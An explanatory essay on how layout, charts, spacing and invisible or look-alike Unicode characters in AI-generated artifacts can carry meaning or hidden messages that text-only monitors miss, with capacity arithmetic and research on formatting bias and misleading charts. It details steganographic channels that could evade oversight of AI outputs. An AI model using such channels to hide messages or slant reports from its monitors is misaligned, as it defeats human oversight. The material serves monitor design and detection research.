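# Meaning carried by the structure of AI-generated artifacts rather than by their words

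## How an artifact can say more than its words

AI models now produce formatted documents, charts, drawings, speech, music and computer programs as well as plain sentences. Anything a model produces for use is an artifact. An artifact has content, usually words, and structure, which includes the order of its parts, the space between them, their size and shape, the timing of a recording, and the names inside a program. Whoever makes the artifact has to decide on its structure, and very often several options would leave the words, or what a program does, unchanged. A structural choice is a choice among such options.

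An artifact's structure can carry meaning that everyone can see, as when large type makes one item look more important than the rest. It can also spell out a message in a code that only certain readers know. A text-only monitor, which is a person or program that reads only the words extracted from an artifact, can miss both kinds of meaning. Much of the oversight of AI systems works by reading text, so it matters how such meaning arises and how much of it an artifact can hold.

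### Open claims and coded messages

Suppose an inspection report describes two faults in a machine, one under a red heading on the first page and the other in a footnote on the last. Most readers will conclude that the first fault is more serious, even though the report doesn't rank them in words. They infer this from ordinary reading habits, without a key to the layout, and they can dispute the ranking as they would a written claim.

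Drawings depend on arrangement even more. The SVG format describes a drawing as text, listing each shape with its position, size and colour. A circle in an SVG file is an eye or a wheel because of where it sits among the other shapes. Language models learn this. In research that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, a model had internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept) for "eyes", "wheels" and "mouth", which became active on the SVG code for those parts.

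To send a coded message, the sender encodes it (the payload) in the structural choices of an ordinary-looking artifact (the carrier). The receiver applies a decoding rule to turn those choices back into the message. To anyone without the rule, the choices look like taste or accident.

One of the best-known examples comes from a prisoner of war, the US Navy commander Jeremiah Denton, whom North Vietnamese forces shot down in July 1965 and held for more than seven years. On 2 May 1966 they had a Japanese reporter interview him for television. Asked about his treatment, Denton said he got adequate food and clothing, and medical care when he required it. As he spoke, he blinked the word TORTURE in Morse code. A transcript of his answer would have suggested that he was treated well. According to the US National Archives' *Scenes From Hell*, naval intelligence reviewed the tape, and the blinks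 were the first clear confirmation that North Vietnam was torturing American prisoners. Denton later guessed that his captors had not found out until 1974.

An inspector has to decide whether an open claim is fair, but most of the difficulty in checking a coded payload is establishing that there is a message at all.

### Steganography, covert channels and side channels

Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content. An outsider who sees encrypted messages knows that two people are exchanging secrets but cannot read them. Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* traces steganography back to Herodotus, who wrote in the fifth century BCE about a ruler who tattooed a message on a slave's shaved head and waited for the hair to grow back. By the strict standard of the cryptographer Christian Cachin, whom the magazine interviewed,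 the sender fails as soon as an adversary detects a message, even if the adversary cannot read it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, put the classical definition in statistical terms, requiring that nobody can tell a message with hidden content from samples of ordinary, innocent messages.

The standard thought experiment is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They can write to each other only through the warden's agents, and the warden reads everything. He allows the letters partly because he hopes to fool a prisoner with a forged one. The prisoners expect this, so they insist on authenticating each letter with extra data that proves who wrote it. The warden agrees because he can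 still read every word, but he overlooks that the extra data can also hold a message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, by Simmons, describes a letter with *m* bits of open message and *r* bits of authentication, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. The prisoners can use *l* of the *r* bits to communicate secretly, which leaves only *r* − *l* bits to guard against forgery. With *r* = 20 and *l* = 5, for example, a warden who forges by guessing succeeds about once in 33,000 tries instead of once in a million. The open message doesn't change, so a warden who reads only that notices nothing. Simmons added that, under reasonable conditions, detecting the channel could be as hard as attacking the underlying cipher.

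As ScienceBlogs (2018) recounts, Simmons found his hidden channel in a disarmament protocol for a "shell game" with American missiles, which was meant to let the other side count the missiles without learning where they were. The scheme was never used, though Simmons attributed this to its cost, not the flaw.

A decade earlier, Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, had studied leaks as a problem in computer security. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program may do its job perfectly and still pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike wrong answers, a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it can't transmit anything to anyone except its caller.

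Lampson listed ways a program could leak data that a careless designer would miss. The program could write a file where its owner can find it, or encode data in the bill for its services. It could also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine could read a message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, a path that nobody intended for information transfer at all. In his university lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Vitaly Shmatikov describes a subtype called the timing channel, which transmits by "when something happens (rather than what)".

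Lampson classed the bill separately, as a legitimate channel that a program can misuse. Many people would now also call the hidden part of such a bill a "covert channel", because the bill's designers meant it to state a price and did not mean its format to carry anything else. An AI model's artifact closely resembles the bill. Somebody has to receive it, so blocking it is not a solution. Lampson advised restricting the bill's form, which could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits"; eliminating the leak would take more drastic measures. His full remedy was to let the customer determine everything that went into the channel. The easier one was to limit the channel's capacity and accept the remaining leak.

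A side channel, by contrast, is a path by which a system reveals information that nobody meant to send. In Lampson's example of machine load, a program that varies its load to send a signal is using a covert channel. But if a program simply works harder on longer files, and an observer works out a file's length from the slowdown, the observer has found a side channel. The two cases differ only in intention and could produce identical measurements, so intention is hard to prove from an artifact alone. With AI models, likewise, an odd pattern of formatting may be a message, or it may be a habit that happens to reveal which model wrote the text.

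### How much a set of choices can carry

Any coded channel has free choices, a decoding rule and a reader who can apply it. A dispute between the lyrics website Genius and Google shows all three. Genius suspected that Google was copying its transcriptions into the boxes of lyrics that appear above search results. This was hard to prove, because two correct transcriptions of a song should look much the same. In August 2016 Genius therefore began to mark some of its lyrics with a mix of straight and curly apostrophes, which most people would never tell apart. According to the court filing, quoted by the technology site htxt.co.za, the 2nd, 5th, 13th, 14th, 16th and 20th apostrophes in each marked song were curly and the rest straight. If straight apostrophes are read as dots and curly ones as dashes, the pattern spells REDHANDED in Morse code. The intended reader was Genius itself, and anyone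 who copied and pasted the lyrics would also copy the message without knowing it.

How much can such a pattern hold? A choice between two options is worth one bit. A choice among *k* options is worth log₂(*k*) bits, so four options give two bits and eight give three. If an artifact has *n* places, each with *k* options, and the maker can choose at each place independently, there are *k* × *k* × … × *k* = *kⁿ* possible patterns. The capacity, meaning the largest number of bits that the choices can carry, is therefore

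log₂(*kⁿ*) = *n* × log₂(*k*) bits.

REDHANDED takes 22 dots and dashes, so *n* = 22 and *k* = 2. That gives a capacity of 22 bits, or 4,194,304 patterns, which is very little text but enough to give each of four million copies of a document its own number. Tracing a leak takes far fewer bits, since five would be enough to tell 32 government ministers apart. According to Quanta Magazine, Margaret Thatcher allegedly had her ministers' word processors reprogrammed in the 1980s so that each left its own pattern of word spacing.

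Twenty-two bits are too few to specify nine letters, which take about 42 bits if each can be any of 26. Morse normally makes up the difference with pauses between letters, but a row of apostrophes has no pauses. Dot-dash-dot could be R, A followed by E, or E followed by N. The programmer Andrew Healey, in *A Tutorial on Tricking Google*, shows how to put Morse into apostrophes and leaves the reader to resolve this ambiguity. The 22 marks can be split into Morse letters in just over a million ways. Genius did not have to work out the right split, because it had written the pattern and only needed to look for a match. Someone searching song lyrics for unknown messages would have no known pattern to match, and could easily report a hidden message where none was placed.

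By Genius's count, which Futurism reports, Google displayed marked lyrics for 116 of 301 songs. According to the federal judge Margo Brodie's *Memorandum & Order* (2020), Genius alleged that the mark vanished from Google's boxes after the press published the trick in June 2019. Genius said it then made a second mark, which spelled GENIUS in two kinds of blank space, and put both marks into some songs. In a number of these, it alleged, Google's version had lost the first mark and kept the second. If that is right, somebody was removing the one pattern that had become public. Google denied wrongdoing and said that the lyrics in Genius's examples came from a supplier, LyricFind. No court tested the evidence. Brodie dismissed the case because she found that copyright law displaced Genius's claims. An appeals court agreed because Genius did not own the copyrights in the lyrics, according to Bloomberg's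 *Google’s Escape From Genius Lyrics Copying Suit Affirmed* (2022).

The formula gives an upper limit, and real channels stay below it for several reasons, one of which is that choices often depend on each other. The order of a ten-item list, for example, can carry just under 22 bits, because an item placed first cannot also be placed second, which leaves only 3,628,800 possible orders. If each place could hold any of the ten items regardless of the others, the capacity would be about 33 bits.

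The need to look ordinary reduces hidden capacity more, because that capacity depends on how much innocent artifacts already vary. Suppose that people who transcribe songs type a curly apostrophe one time in a hundred. A sender who uses curly ones for half the marks can send the full 22 bits, but anyone who counts apostrophes will notice. A sender who keeps to the usual mixture, so that counting reveals nothing, can send on average no more than about 1.8 bits in the same 22 places.

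A message carried by an artifact's structure also has to get through noise, to a reader who may miss parts of it. The Colombian army faced this problem in 2010, when it wanted to reach soldiers and police officers whom FARC guerrillas were holding in jungle camps. The BBC's *How a secret message in a Colombian song gave hostages hope* describes how an advertising team wrote a sentimental pop song, "Better Days", and worked Morse code into it on a synthesizer. The message was "19 people rescued. You're next. Don't lose hope." Colombian soldiers learn Morse in basic training, so the hostages already knew how to decode it. *Hiding a Morse Code Message in a Pop Song* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the producer Carlos Portela, who explains that skilled operators can follow 40 words a minute, but that the song would have sounded like dance music at that rate. About 20 words fitted into the length of a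 chorus. Some versions were too obvious, and listeners could not understand others. In the end the team put the message in three times, so two thirds of the space it took up was repetition to make sure it was understood.

More than 130 rural stations played the song. The evidence that it worked is thinner than the story's fame suggests. An army colonel, José Espejo, told the BBC that one rescued hostage had spoken of hearing the code and passing its meaning on to other captives. Any guerrilla who noticed the code and knew Morse could have read the message, a risk that Espejo thought worth taking.

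### Structure compared with wording

A sender can also hide a message in the choice of words, for instance by picking between two synonyms. The message is then in the text itself, but the arithmetic is the same, and eight places with two options each carry eight bits. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a short example in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*. Eight words have 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters. If an even length stands for 0 and an odd length for 1, the words encode 01110011, the standard computer code for the letter "s". To change one of those bits, the writer has to find a different word that still makes sense, whereas swapping a curly apostrophe for a straight one doesn't affect the meaning.

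The difference matters most for the monitor. Someone who reads the extracted text can see all eight word lengths and could in principle find the "s". If the message was in the spacing, colours or pauses, extraction may have removed it, in which case even a careful reading of the words won't recover it.

A reader can have the whole text and still miss a message hidden in its structure. Tailor and colleagues gave three small language models the same 158 texts, each with a message in its word lengths. The models were told the general code but not that word lengths carried it. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. On 72 texts with various hidden patterns, instructions on how to extract the symbols raised Claude-Haiku-4.5 from 5 recoveries to 57, and GPT-5.4-mini from 16 to 30. One reader's failure to find a message is therefore weak evidence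 that a text contains none. Anwar and colleagues define a signal as steganographic if it is more useful to a reader who knows the code than to an equally capable reader who does not.

A secret rule can still be worked out eventually. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that the AI model took less than a day to solve a 64-number cryptogram that had gone unsolved for 370 years, without being given the rule. However, the cryptogram was recognizably a puzzle, while a monitor checking an ordinary-looking invoice has no hint that there is anything to decode.

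Richer outputs raise both numbers in the formula. A plain paragraph offers a few optional commas and line breaks, while a drawing in SVG may have hundreds of shapes. The usual six-digit code for a colour has 16.8 million values, so a single colour can carry at most 24 bits, more than all 22 of Genius's apostrophes. Most of those colours would look wrong in any given drawing, so the usable share is much smaller, but it is not negligible. *GVIS* (2026) presents a method for placing a message in a vector drawing, the kind that SVG describes, without visible loss of quality. Sound has even more room. One researcher estimated for Quanta Magazine in 2023 that half a minute of machine-generated voicemail could conceal about 225 kilobytes, some 80,000 times what the apostrophes held. People designed both of these systems to hide messages, so they are evidence of how much room such formats have, not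 of what models do with it unprompted. Richer formats also give a model more visible choices, such as where the axis of a chart starts and which row of a table comes first.

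## Claims made openly by layout, emphasis and charts

Readers tend to assume that the rows of a table are ordered for a reason. If a report lists four suppliers without explaining the order, many readers will take the first to be the best or the largest. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature, meaning something an audience infers from how a person puts a message, beyond what the words state. One of his tests was whether the writer can cancel the suggestion without self-contradiction. A note that the suppliers are listed alphabetically cancels the implied ranking without contradicting any entry in the table.

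Bold type suggests importance, as the red heading did in the inspection report, and a column of numbers suggests that its entries are comparable. If a column headed "Faults" gives 3 for supplier A and 9 for supplier B, readers will conclude that A is more reliable. But if A's count covers one month and B's covers a year, A had 3 faults a month and B had 0.75, so A's fault rate is four times B's. Both numbers are correct, and no sentence in the report states that they cover the same period. Readers assume it because the numbers are in the same column.

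### An axis that starts above zero

Readers judge the values in a bar chart by the length of the bars. If the axis starts at zero, a bar for 52 is 4% taller than a bar for 50, which matches the data. If the axis starts at 49, the bars are 3 units and 1 unit tall, so the first is three times as tall as the second, although they are still labeled 52 and 50.

The same sum works for any pair of bars. Call the smaller value *a*, the larger *b*, and the starting point of the axis *c*. As a share of the smaller bar, the drawn difference is (*b* − *a*) / (*a* − *c*), while the real difference is (*b* − *a*) / *a*. Dividing the first by the second gives the exaggeration:

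*a* / (*a* − *c*).

In the example this is 50 / 1 = 50, because the drawing shows a 200% difference where the data differ by 4%. The formula no longer includes the larger value, so the exaggeration depends on how close to the smaller value the axis starts. An axis that starts at 40 exaggerates the difference by a factor of five, and one that starts at 25 doubles it.

Starting an axis at zero can also mislead. Body temperatures of 37 and 39 °C, drawn as bars from zero, differ in height by about 5%, which makes a fever look insignificant. Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, in *Truncating the Y-Axis*, give examples in which cutting the axis helps readers and others in which it harms them, depending on what the chart is for. Any starting point suggests how big a difference has to be before it matters, and a checker has to know something about the subject to tell whether that suggestion is fair.

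### How people read distorted charts

Pandey, Rall and colleagues (2015), in *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, made one of the first systematic attempts to measure the effect. They built four charts, each with a common distortion, and asked people recruited online to interpret them. A student commentary on the paper lists the distortions as a truncated axis (one that doesn't start at zero), an inverted axis, a stretched or squashed line chart, and areas that stand for quantities. An inverted axis can reverse the message, making a rise look like a fall, while the other distortions exaggerate or understate it. According to the commentary, changing the line chart's proportions misled people most. *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs* later compared 14 types of misleading graph and found that they significantly lowered viewers' accuracy.

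*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) provides the best evidence on truncated bars. Across its five studies, 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was truncated. The effect persisted after people were taught about it, and skill with graphs did not predict who would be affected more. Doctoral students in quantitative fields and in the humanities were both susceptible, though the quantitative students resisted slightly better when nobody had warned them about truncated axes.

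Correll and colleagues found much the same in a series of online experiments, where the effect persisted even when a visible mark showed that the axis had been cut. A label that reads "49" at the foot of the axis gives the reader everything needed to correct the impression, but the taller bar still looks much taller. Lists are different because the reader infers the ranking, and can withdraw that conclusion after reading a note that the order is alphabetical.

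Not every experiment has found a strong effect. In a randomised trial, Driessen, Vos and colleagues showed people a line chart in one of two contexts, with either a normal axis or a truncated one that exaggerated a rise. The truncated chart misled people less than expected. The results may differ partly because Yang and her co-authors measured how large a difference looked, while Driessen and colleagues were also interested in people's opinions, which depend on much besides one chart. It seems safe to say that truncation changes what most people see in a bar chart, but whether it changes what they believe about the world is less certain.

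### Formatting and the scoring of AI answers

Formatting also affects how people and models rate AI systems' answers. Developers train many models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between answers and scores new ones. In 2024 researchers reported that widely used reward models favoured lists, bold type, links and emojis, and that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to create such a preference. In the same year Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, introduced a correction called style control. It adds an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to the statistical model that turns votes into ratings, so a system gets less credit for wins that its formatting alone would predict.

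Developers now often use language models instead of human raters to judge answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured how much formatting affects the verdicts of five such judges. Each judge compared two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for headings, bold type and lists. The right verdict was therefore always a tie. Soumik scored each judge by the share of pairs in which it preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose, so 0 means no bias and 1 means that markdown always won.

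Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3-70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. If a judge never declared a tie, a score of 0.76 would mean it chose markdown 88% of the time. The bias towards whichever answer came first, a much better-known problem, was at most 0.04.

Markdown may be easier to read, which would justify the judges' preference for it. To check this, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. This sample is too small to establish how far human readers share the preference, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of these judges favor markdown much more than people do.

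Asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced bias to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Another method combined this reasoning with a scoring guide and a second run in the opposite order. It raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on a separate benchmark by 11.5 percentage points, but Claude's preference for markdown also rose slightly, to 0.73. A judge can therefore become more accurate overall and remain just as easy to sway with formatting. Soumik recommends giving both answers the same format (normalisation) before the judge sees them. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

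### Models that read misleading charts

People increasingly use multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text, to read charts for them. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 800 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair showed the same data, but one had a misleading design. The models were asked neutral questions that did not hint that anything might be wrong. An inverted axis significantly changed the answers of all ten models. Altered proportions did so for nine, and a truncated axis for seven.

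A changed answer isn't necessarily a worse one, since a model may already be wrong about the honest chart. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, therefore measured how much further from the truth the misleading chart moved each model. The answers lay on a seven-point scale. If *G* is the correct answer, *O* the model's answer for the honest chart and *M* its answer for the misleading one, the pair scores

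|*M* − *G*| − |*O* − *G*|.

When the correct answer is 3 and a model's answer moves from 4 to 6, its error grows from 1 to 3 and the pair scores 2. Averaged over a hundred pairs with inverted axes, eight of ten models scored between 1.97 and 2.61, roughly the distance between "slight increase" and "slight decrease". The other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.18 and 0.39, and truncated axes made almost no difference to either. In the 2025 study, however, truncated axes significantly shifted Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. The later study used an expanded set of charts, so a good result may depend as much on the charts as on the model.

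Misreading a chart matters more when the model then acts on it. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested thirteen models as agents that operate a web browser. Each task was a small website where the agent looked at a chart on a dashboard and then chose an action on a form, such as which region to send for priority review. The form offered the correct action, an irrelevant one, and one that a person misled by the chart would choose. Each of the 140 tasks had two versions that differed only in whether the chart was honest or misleading.

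The agents succeeded 77.4% of the time with honest charts and 43.2% with misleading ones. When the chart was misleading, they failed nearly half of the tasks they could do with the honest one. In 616 of these 689 failures (89%), the agent took the action the misleading chart suggested. Skill with honest charts offered little protection against misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate with honest charts (87.1%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest (60.7%), but both scored exactly 45% with misleading charts. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on misleading charts, at 54.3%. Models released since then may do better.

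As with people, a warning helped only a little. Li and colleagues added a general caution about misleading charts to the instructions of six agents, and their average success on such charts rose from 40.8% to 45.6%, still far below the 76.4% for charts that were not misleading. GPT-5.5 improved substantially, while several others hardly changed or got worse. A longer set of instructions for verifying charts did no better. With these instructions, an agent built on GPT-5.4 passed 20 misleading-chart tasks it had previously failed, but failed 17 it had previously passed.

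Having a model describe how a chart is built before it answers looks more promising. Mahbub and colleagues had one model turn the picture into a structured description of its data, axes and scales. A second model then answered the question using both the picture and the description. Neither was warned about deception. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error score fell 76%, from 0.099 to 0.024, although that model was already hard to mislead. The method reduced the error in most of the other models too, generally by less. It probably works because the description lists an inverted axis explicitly, whereas in the picture the falling line is much easier to notice than the order of the numbers beside it. But the method depends on the first model noticing which way the axis runs, and *LLMs have Visualization Literacy (2026)* still describes language models as weak at recognising misleading charts.

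### Whether this is more than style

One fair objection is that these uses of layout, emphasis and charts are ordinary style. People truncated axes long before AI models did, usually without meaning to deceive anyone. Chiacchia (2021), in *Misleading Visualizations in Social and Personality Psychology*, examined graphs of answers on rating scales and found that 62% did not show the full scale. On average, those graphs left out about half of it. A monitor that flagged every truncated axis would flag most of the graphs in that study. Headings and bold type give even less cause for suspicion, and most readers welcome them.

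The objection is right that these choices are common and that any one of them proves little, but it doesn't follow that a checker can ignore them. Suppose an AI model writes a one-page comparison of the two suppliers from earlier, and a monitor extracts the sentences and checks each against the records. Supplier A passed 52 tests and Supplier B passed 50. A had 3 faults and B had 9. Every statement is true, so the monitor approves the page.

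A manager, however, sees Supplier A first, in bold. A's bar is three times as tall as B's because the axis starts at 49, and the table sets one month of A's faults beside a year of B's. The manager concludes that A is much the better choice, when in fact it passed barely more tests than B and breaks down four times as often. The page as a whole makes a false claim, but none of its sentences is false, so the monitor would not catch the error by checking more sentences or checking them more carefully. Somebody has to ask what a reader would conclude from the page and then check whether that is true.

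Some of the missing information may be in the text, since a footnote could give the two periods. But the heights of the bars are lost when a monitor extracts only the words. Readers can't be relied on to correct the impression either, since Yang and her co-authors found that most people, including those who knew about truncated axes, saw the difference as larger than it was. If the reader is a web agent of the kind that Li and colleagues tested, it may place the order with supplier A before any person has looked at the page.

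The case for including layout in oversight is strongest when someone relies on a model's own account, such as a summary of its test results, to decide whether to trust the model or approve an action it proposes. Not every slanted chart is a safety problem, and a flattened line on a chart in a sales presentation is its audience's concern.

### Habit and intent

Experts disagree about whether deception requires an intention to deceive. *Avoiding Deception* quotes Pandey and colleagues, who defined a deceptive visualisation as one that may create a belief different from the actual message, "designed with or without an intent to deceive". The visualisation designer Andy Kirk objected that calling a visualisation deceptive implies a deliberate attempt to mislead. The broader definition is more useful for checking an artifact, because the manager in the example chooses the wrong supplier either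 way. Intent matters when deciding what to do about the model. A model that misleads out of habit needs better training or a house style for charts, but one that slants its reports on purpose cannot be trusted to write later reports either.

There is little evidence of intent. *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) showed that models instructed to mislead produced charts that kept the data intact but lowered the accuracy of both people and other models. The other models' accuracy fell by an average of 17.2 percentage points on charts similar to the examples supplied. This finding concerns misuse by people, not how often a model slants a chart when nobody asks, and there appears to be no published measurement of that.

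Heavy formatting may have a simpler explanation. If the judge that scores a model's answers prefers markdown whatever the content, training will push the model to use it in the same way. The model needs no aim beyond a high score, or even any representation of how formatting affects readers. The same process could also produce misleading layouts if those score well, but it doesn't require the model to conceal anything. Soumik's figures for the judges fit this explanation without further assumptions.

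Researchers could tell the two apart by checking which option the distortion favours. If a model truncates axes only out of habit, it should do so about as often when this weakens its preferred conclusion as when it strengthens it. Researchers could give the model the same numbers twice, with the names of the two options swapped, and compare the charts. If the axis starts at zero whenever the favoured option is behind, and at 49 whenever it is ahead, habit alone would be a poor explanation. Even then, the model might only be imitating people, because it also learns from charts that people slanted this way to persuade.

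## Signals in spacing, characters and document formatting

A document's formatting can also carry a coded message, and some early computer research on such codes had a commercial purpose. Publishers in the early 1990s wanted to sell documents over computer networks, but they feared that one customer would pass a copy to hundreds of others. *Electronic Marking and Identification Techniques to Discourage Document Copying* (Brassil, Low and colleagues, 1994) proposed giving each customer a slightly different copy, so that publishers could trace a leaked one to its buyer.

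### Shifted lines and extra spaces

Line-shift coding marks a document by moving whole lines of text up or down very slightly. In the tested version, every other line of a paragraph stays in place, and each line in between moves either up or down, so each moved line carries one bit. To read the mark, a program scans the page and compares the gaps above and below each moved line. If the gap above is wider, the line has moved down. The test pages had at least 19 moved lines, enough to tell 2¹⁹ = 524,288 copies apart.

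The shifts were as small as 1/300 of an inch, less than a tenth of a millimetre, the finest step an ordinary laser printer of the time could make. Casual readers do not notice them. Photocopying blurs and tilts a page, and each copy of a copy is worse than the last, but the researchers could still recover the whole mark from a tenth-generation photocopy. The method is this robust because noise changes the edges of individual letters more or less at random, and these errors largely cancel out when the program averages the position of all the ink in a long line of text.

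Word-shift coding moves words sideways within a line. A program slightly narrows the widest gap and widens the narrowest by the same amount, so the line keeps its length. Justified text already has uneven gaps, so these shifts are harder to notice than moved lines, but the decoder needs a record of the original spacing to detect them. Brassil and colleagues also proposed lengthening or shortening the upright strokes of letters such as b, d and h by a pixel or so. A single word can often hold two or more of these marks.

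Marks like these exist only in the image of a page or in the file that describes its layout. Retyping the document, running it through optical character recognition, or extracting its text for a text-only monitor keeps the words but removes the marks.

Plain text has no adjustable line heights, but its spaces can carry data. Walter Bender and colleagues at MIT described several "open space" methods in *Techniques for Data Hiding* (1996). A writer can encode one bit per sentence by putting either one or two spaces after it, which they estimated at about one bit for every 160 characters. The writer can also add spaces at the ends of lines, where nobody sees them. A line that can end in any of eight numbers of spaces carries log₂(8) = 3 bits.

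Extra spaces are characters in the file, so they can survive the text extraction that destroys a line shift. But spaces at the end of a line disappear on paper, where a line shift survives. Web pages also normally display any run of spaces as one, and many text editors delete spaces at the ends of lines when they save a file.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, called a code point, so that computers can exchange text in any script. Readers can't tell many of these characters apart. Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different code points, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", which look identical in most fonts. Other characters are invisible, such as the zero-width space, which marks where software may break a line.

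In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much information invisible and look-alike characters could carry in 40 language varieties. English could carry 7.09 bits per character, so four characters could hold more than all 22 of Genius's apostrophes. About 2.30 of these bits come from the gaps between characters. Each gap can stay empty or hold one of four invisible characters, which gives five options, or log₂(5) ≈ 2.32 bits. The figure per character is slightly lower because there are slightly fewer gaps than characters. The remaining 4.78 bits come from swapping visible characters for look-alikes, averaged over how often English uses each character. Khmer, whose letters have few look-alikes, could carry only 2.14 bits per character in total.

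The English figure includes many substitutes that a reader would notice, such as the extra-wide letters Unicode includes for East Asian typesetting. If a sender uses only the look-alikes that Unicode's security rules allow in identifiers, the 4.78 bits fall to 1.42, which is still a lot for a channel that doesn't change the wording.

Copying and pasting is an unreliable way to remove these characters. Some programs drop the zero-width ones, and Nemecek and colleagues assumed this loss when they modelled copying. Under that assumption, a detector with the secret key and the original text needed only about two characters of English, but 93 of Lao, to find the remaining look-alikes. Many programs keep all the hidden characters. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) tested 256 bytes of tag characters, an obsolete and invisible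 set that mirrors plain English letters, digits and punctuation. The hidden text survived intact in Word, Google Docs, e-mail, Slack and text exported from PDF files, but posts on X and some versions of Apple Notes lost it.

Unicode normalisation, which many systems apply automatically, has a stricter form that turns extra-wide and mathematical letters into plain ones but leaves the Cyrillic "a" unchanged. Unicode also publishes a separate list that maps known look-alikes to a common form. Nemecek and colleagues erased the mark in every language by applying both the stricter normalisation and this list, and removing invisible characters and unusual spaces.

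A program can easily find such characters by listing every code point in an English document and flagging those that English text rarely uses. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) describes how a person can do the same by looking at the file's raw bytes. But these characters can have legitimate uses. Some scripts need zero-width joiners to combine letters correctly, and some emoji use them to join several parts, so a filter that deletes them all will damage legitimate text.

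### Patterns made of ordinary characters

A scan for unusual characters can't detect a signal made only of characters that belong in the document. Like Genius's two apostrophes, many English punctuation options come in pairs. A writer can use a spaced or unspaced dash, type three full stops or a single ellipsis character, and include or omit the comma before "and" in a list. Each choice carries at most one bit, and readers can see it if they look. Automatic punctuation in a word processor removes some of these choices, and an editor who applies a house style removes most of the rest.

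Consider a list of 30 items, each of which may or may not end in a full stop. With *n* = 30 and *k* = 2, the capacity is

30 × log₂(2) = 30 bits,

or 1,073,741,824 patterns. That is enough for any six letters of the alphabet. But most writers put a full stop after every item or after none, and a perfectly tidy list has only those two patterns, so it carries one bit.

Suppose the sender relies on people's carelessness and breaks the convention in no more than two items. For each convention there is one pattern without exceptions, 30 with one exception and 435 with two, which makes

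2 × (1 + 30 + 435) = 932 patterns.

This is just under 10 bits, or two letters. A random 30-bit message would produce a list this tidy less than once in a million times, so a sender who uses the full capacity will almost certainly produce a list that looks odd, though it may only look careless. Anyone who then makes the full stops consistent will destroy the message without knowing it existed.

In markdown, a bulleted list can use a hyphen, an asterisk or a plus sign, and all three look the same on the finished page. The choice carries log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 bits, usually per list rather than per item, because in most versions of markdown a change of sign starts a new list. A monitor can see the signs if it reads the markdown source. Converting the document to another format and back usually resets them.

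Readers see heading levels as larger or smaller type, but a monitor that extracts only the words misses them. A choice between two levels can carry at most one bit per heading, and in practice it carries much less because the levels have to make sense as an outline. Pasting the document as plain text removes the levels.

In an acrostic, letters in certain positions spell a message. In 2009 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger of California sent the state assembly a veto letter in which the first letters of seven successive lines spelled an obscene insult. His office called it a coincidence. The insult depended on where the lines broke, so pasting the letter into a narrower window would have removed it. Daniel Kammen, a US science envoy, spelled IMPEACH with the first letters of the paragraphs in his 2017 resignation letter. This acrostic was more durable because paragraph breaks usually survive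 copying, so someone would have to reorder or rewrite the paragraphs to remove it.

Each position in an acrostic would carry about 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally available, but it carries less because the sentences have to make sense. A writer often has to adjust the wording to get the right letter, so an acrostic is only partly a structural choice. The words of an acrostic reach a text-only monitor intact, but the monitor has to check the right letters. Checking first letters would miss the message in the classic example "I'm feeling really stuffy. Emily's medicine wasn't strong enough without another febrifuge," where the second letters of the words spell "meet me at nine".

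A monitor could also check second letters, last letters or every third word, but it might then find a message by chance. If all letters were equally common, the odds of seven initials spelling one particular phrase would be about one in 8 billion. A chance match is far more likely if the monitor accepts any suggestive phrase, under any of a hundred rules, anywhere in a large archive.

### How models read characters that people cannot see

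Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are typically words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The numbers do not depend on what the characters look like. The Latin and Cyrillic versions of "a", which look alike, get different numbers, just as "a" and "b" do, and an invisible character becomes one or more numbers in the sequence like any other character.

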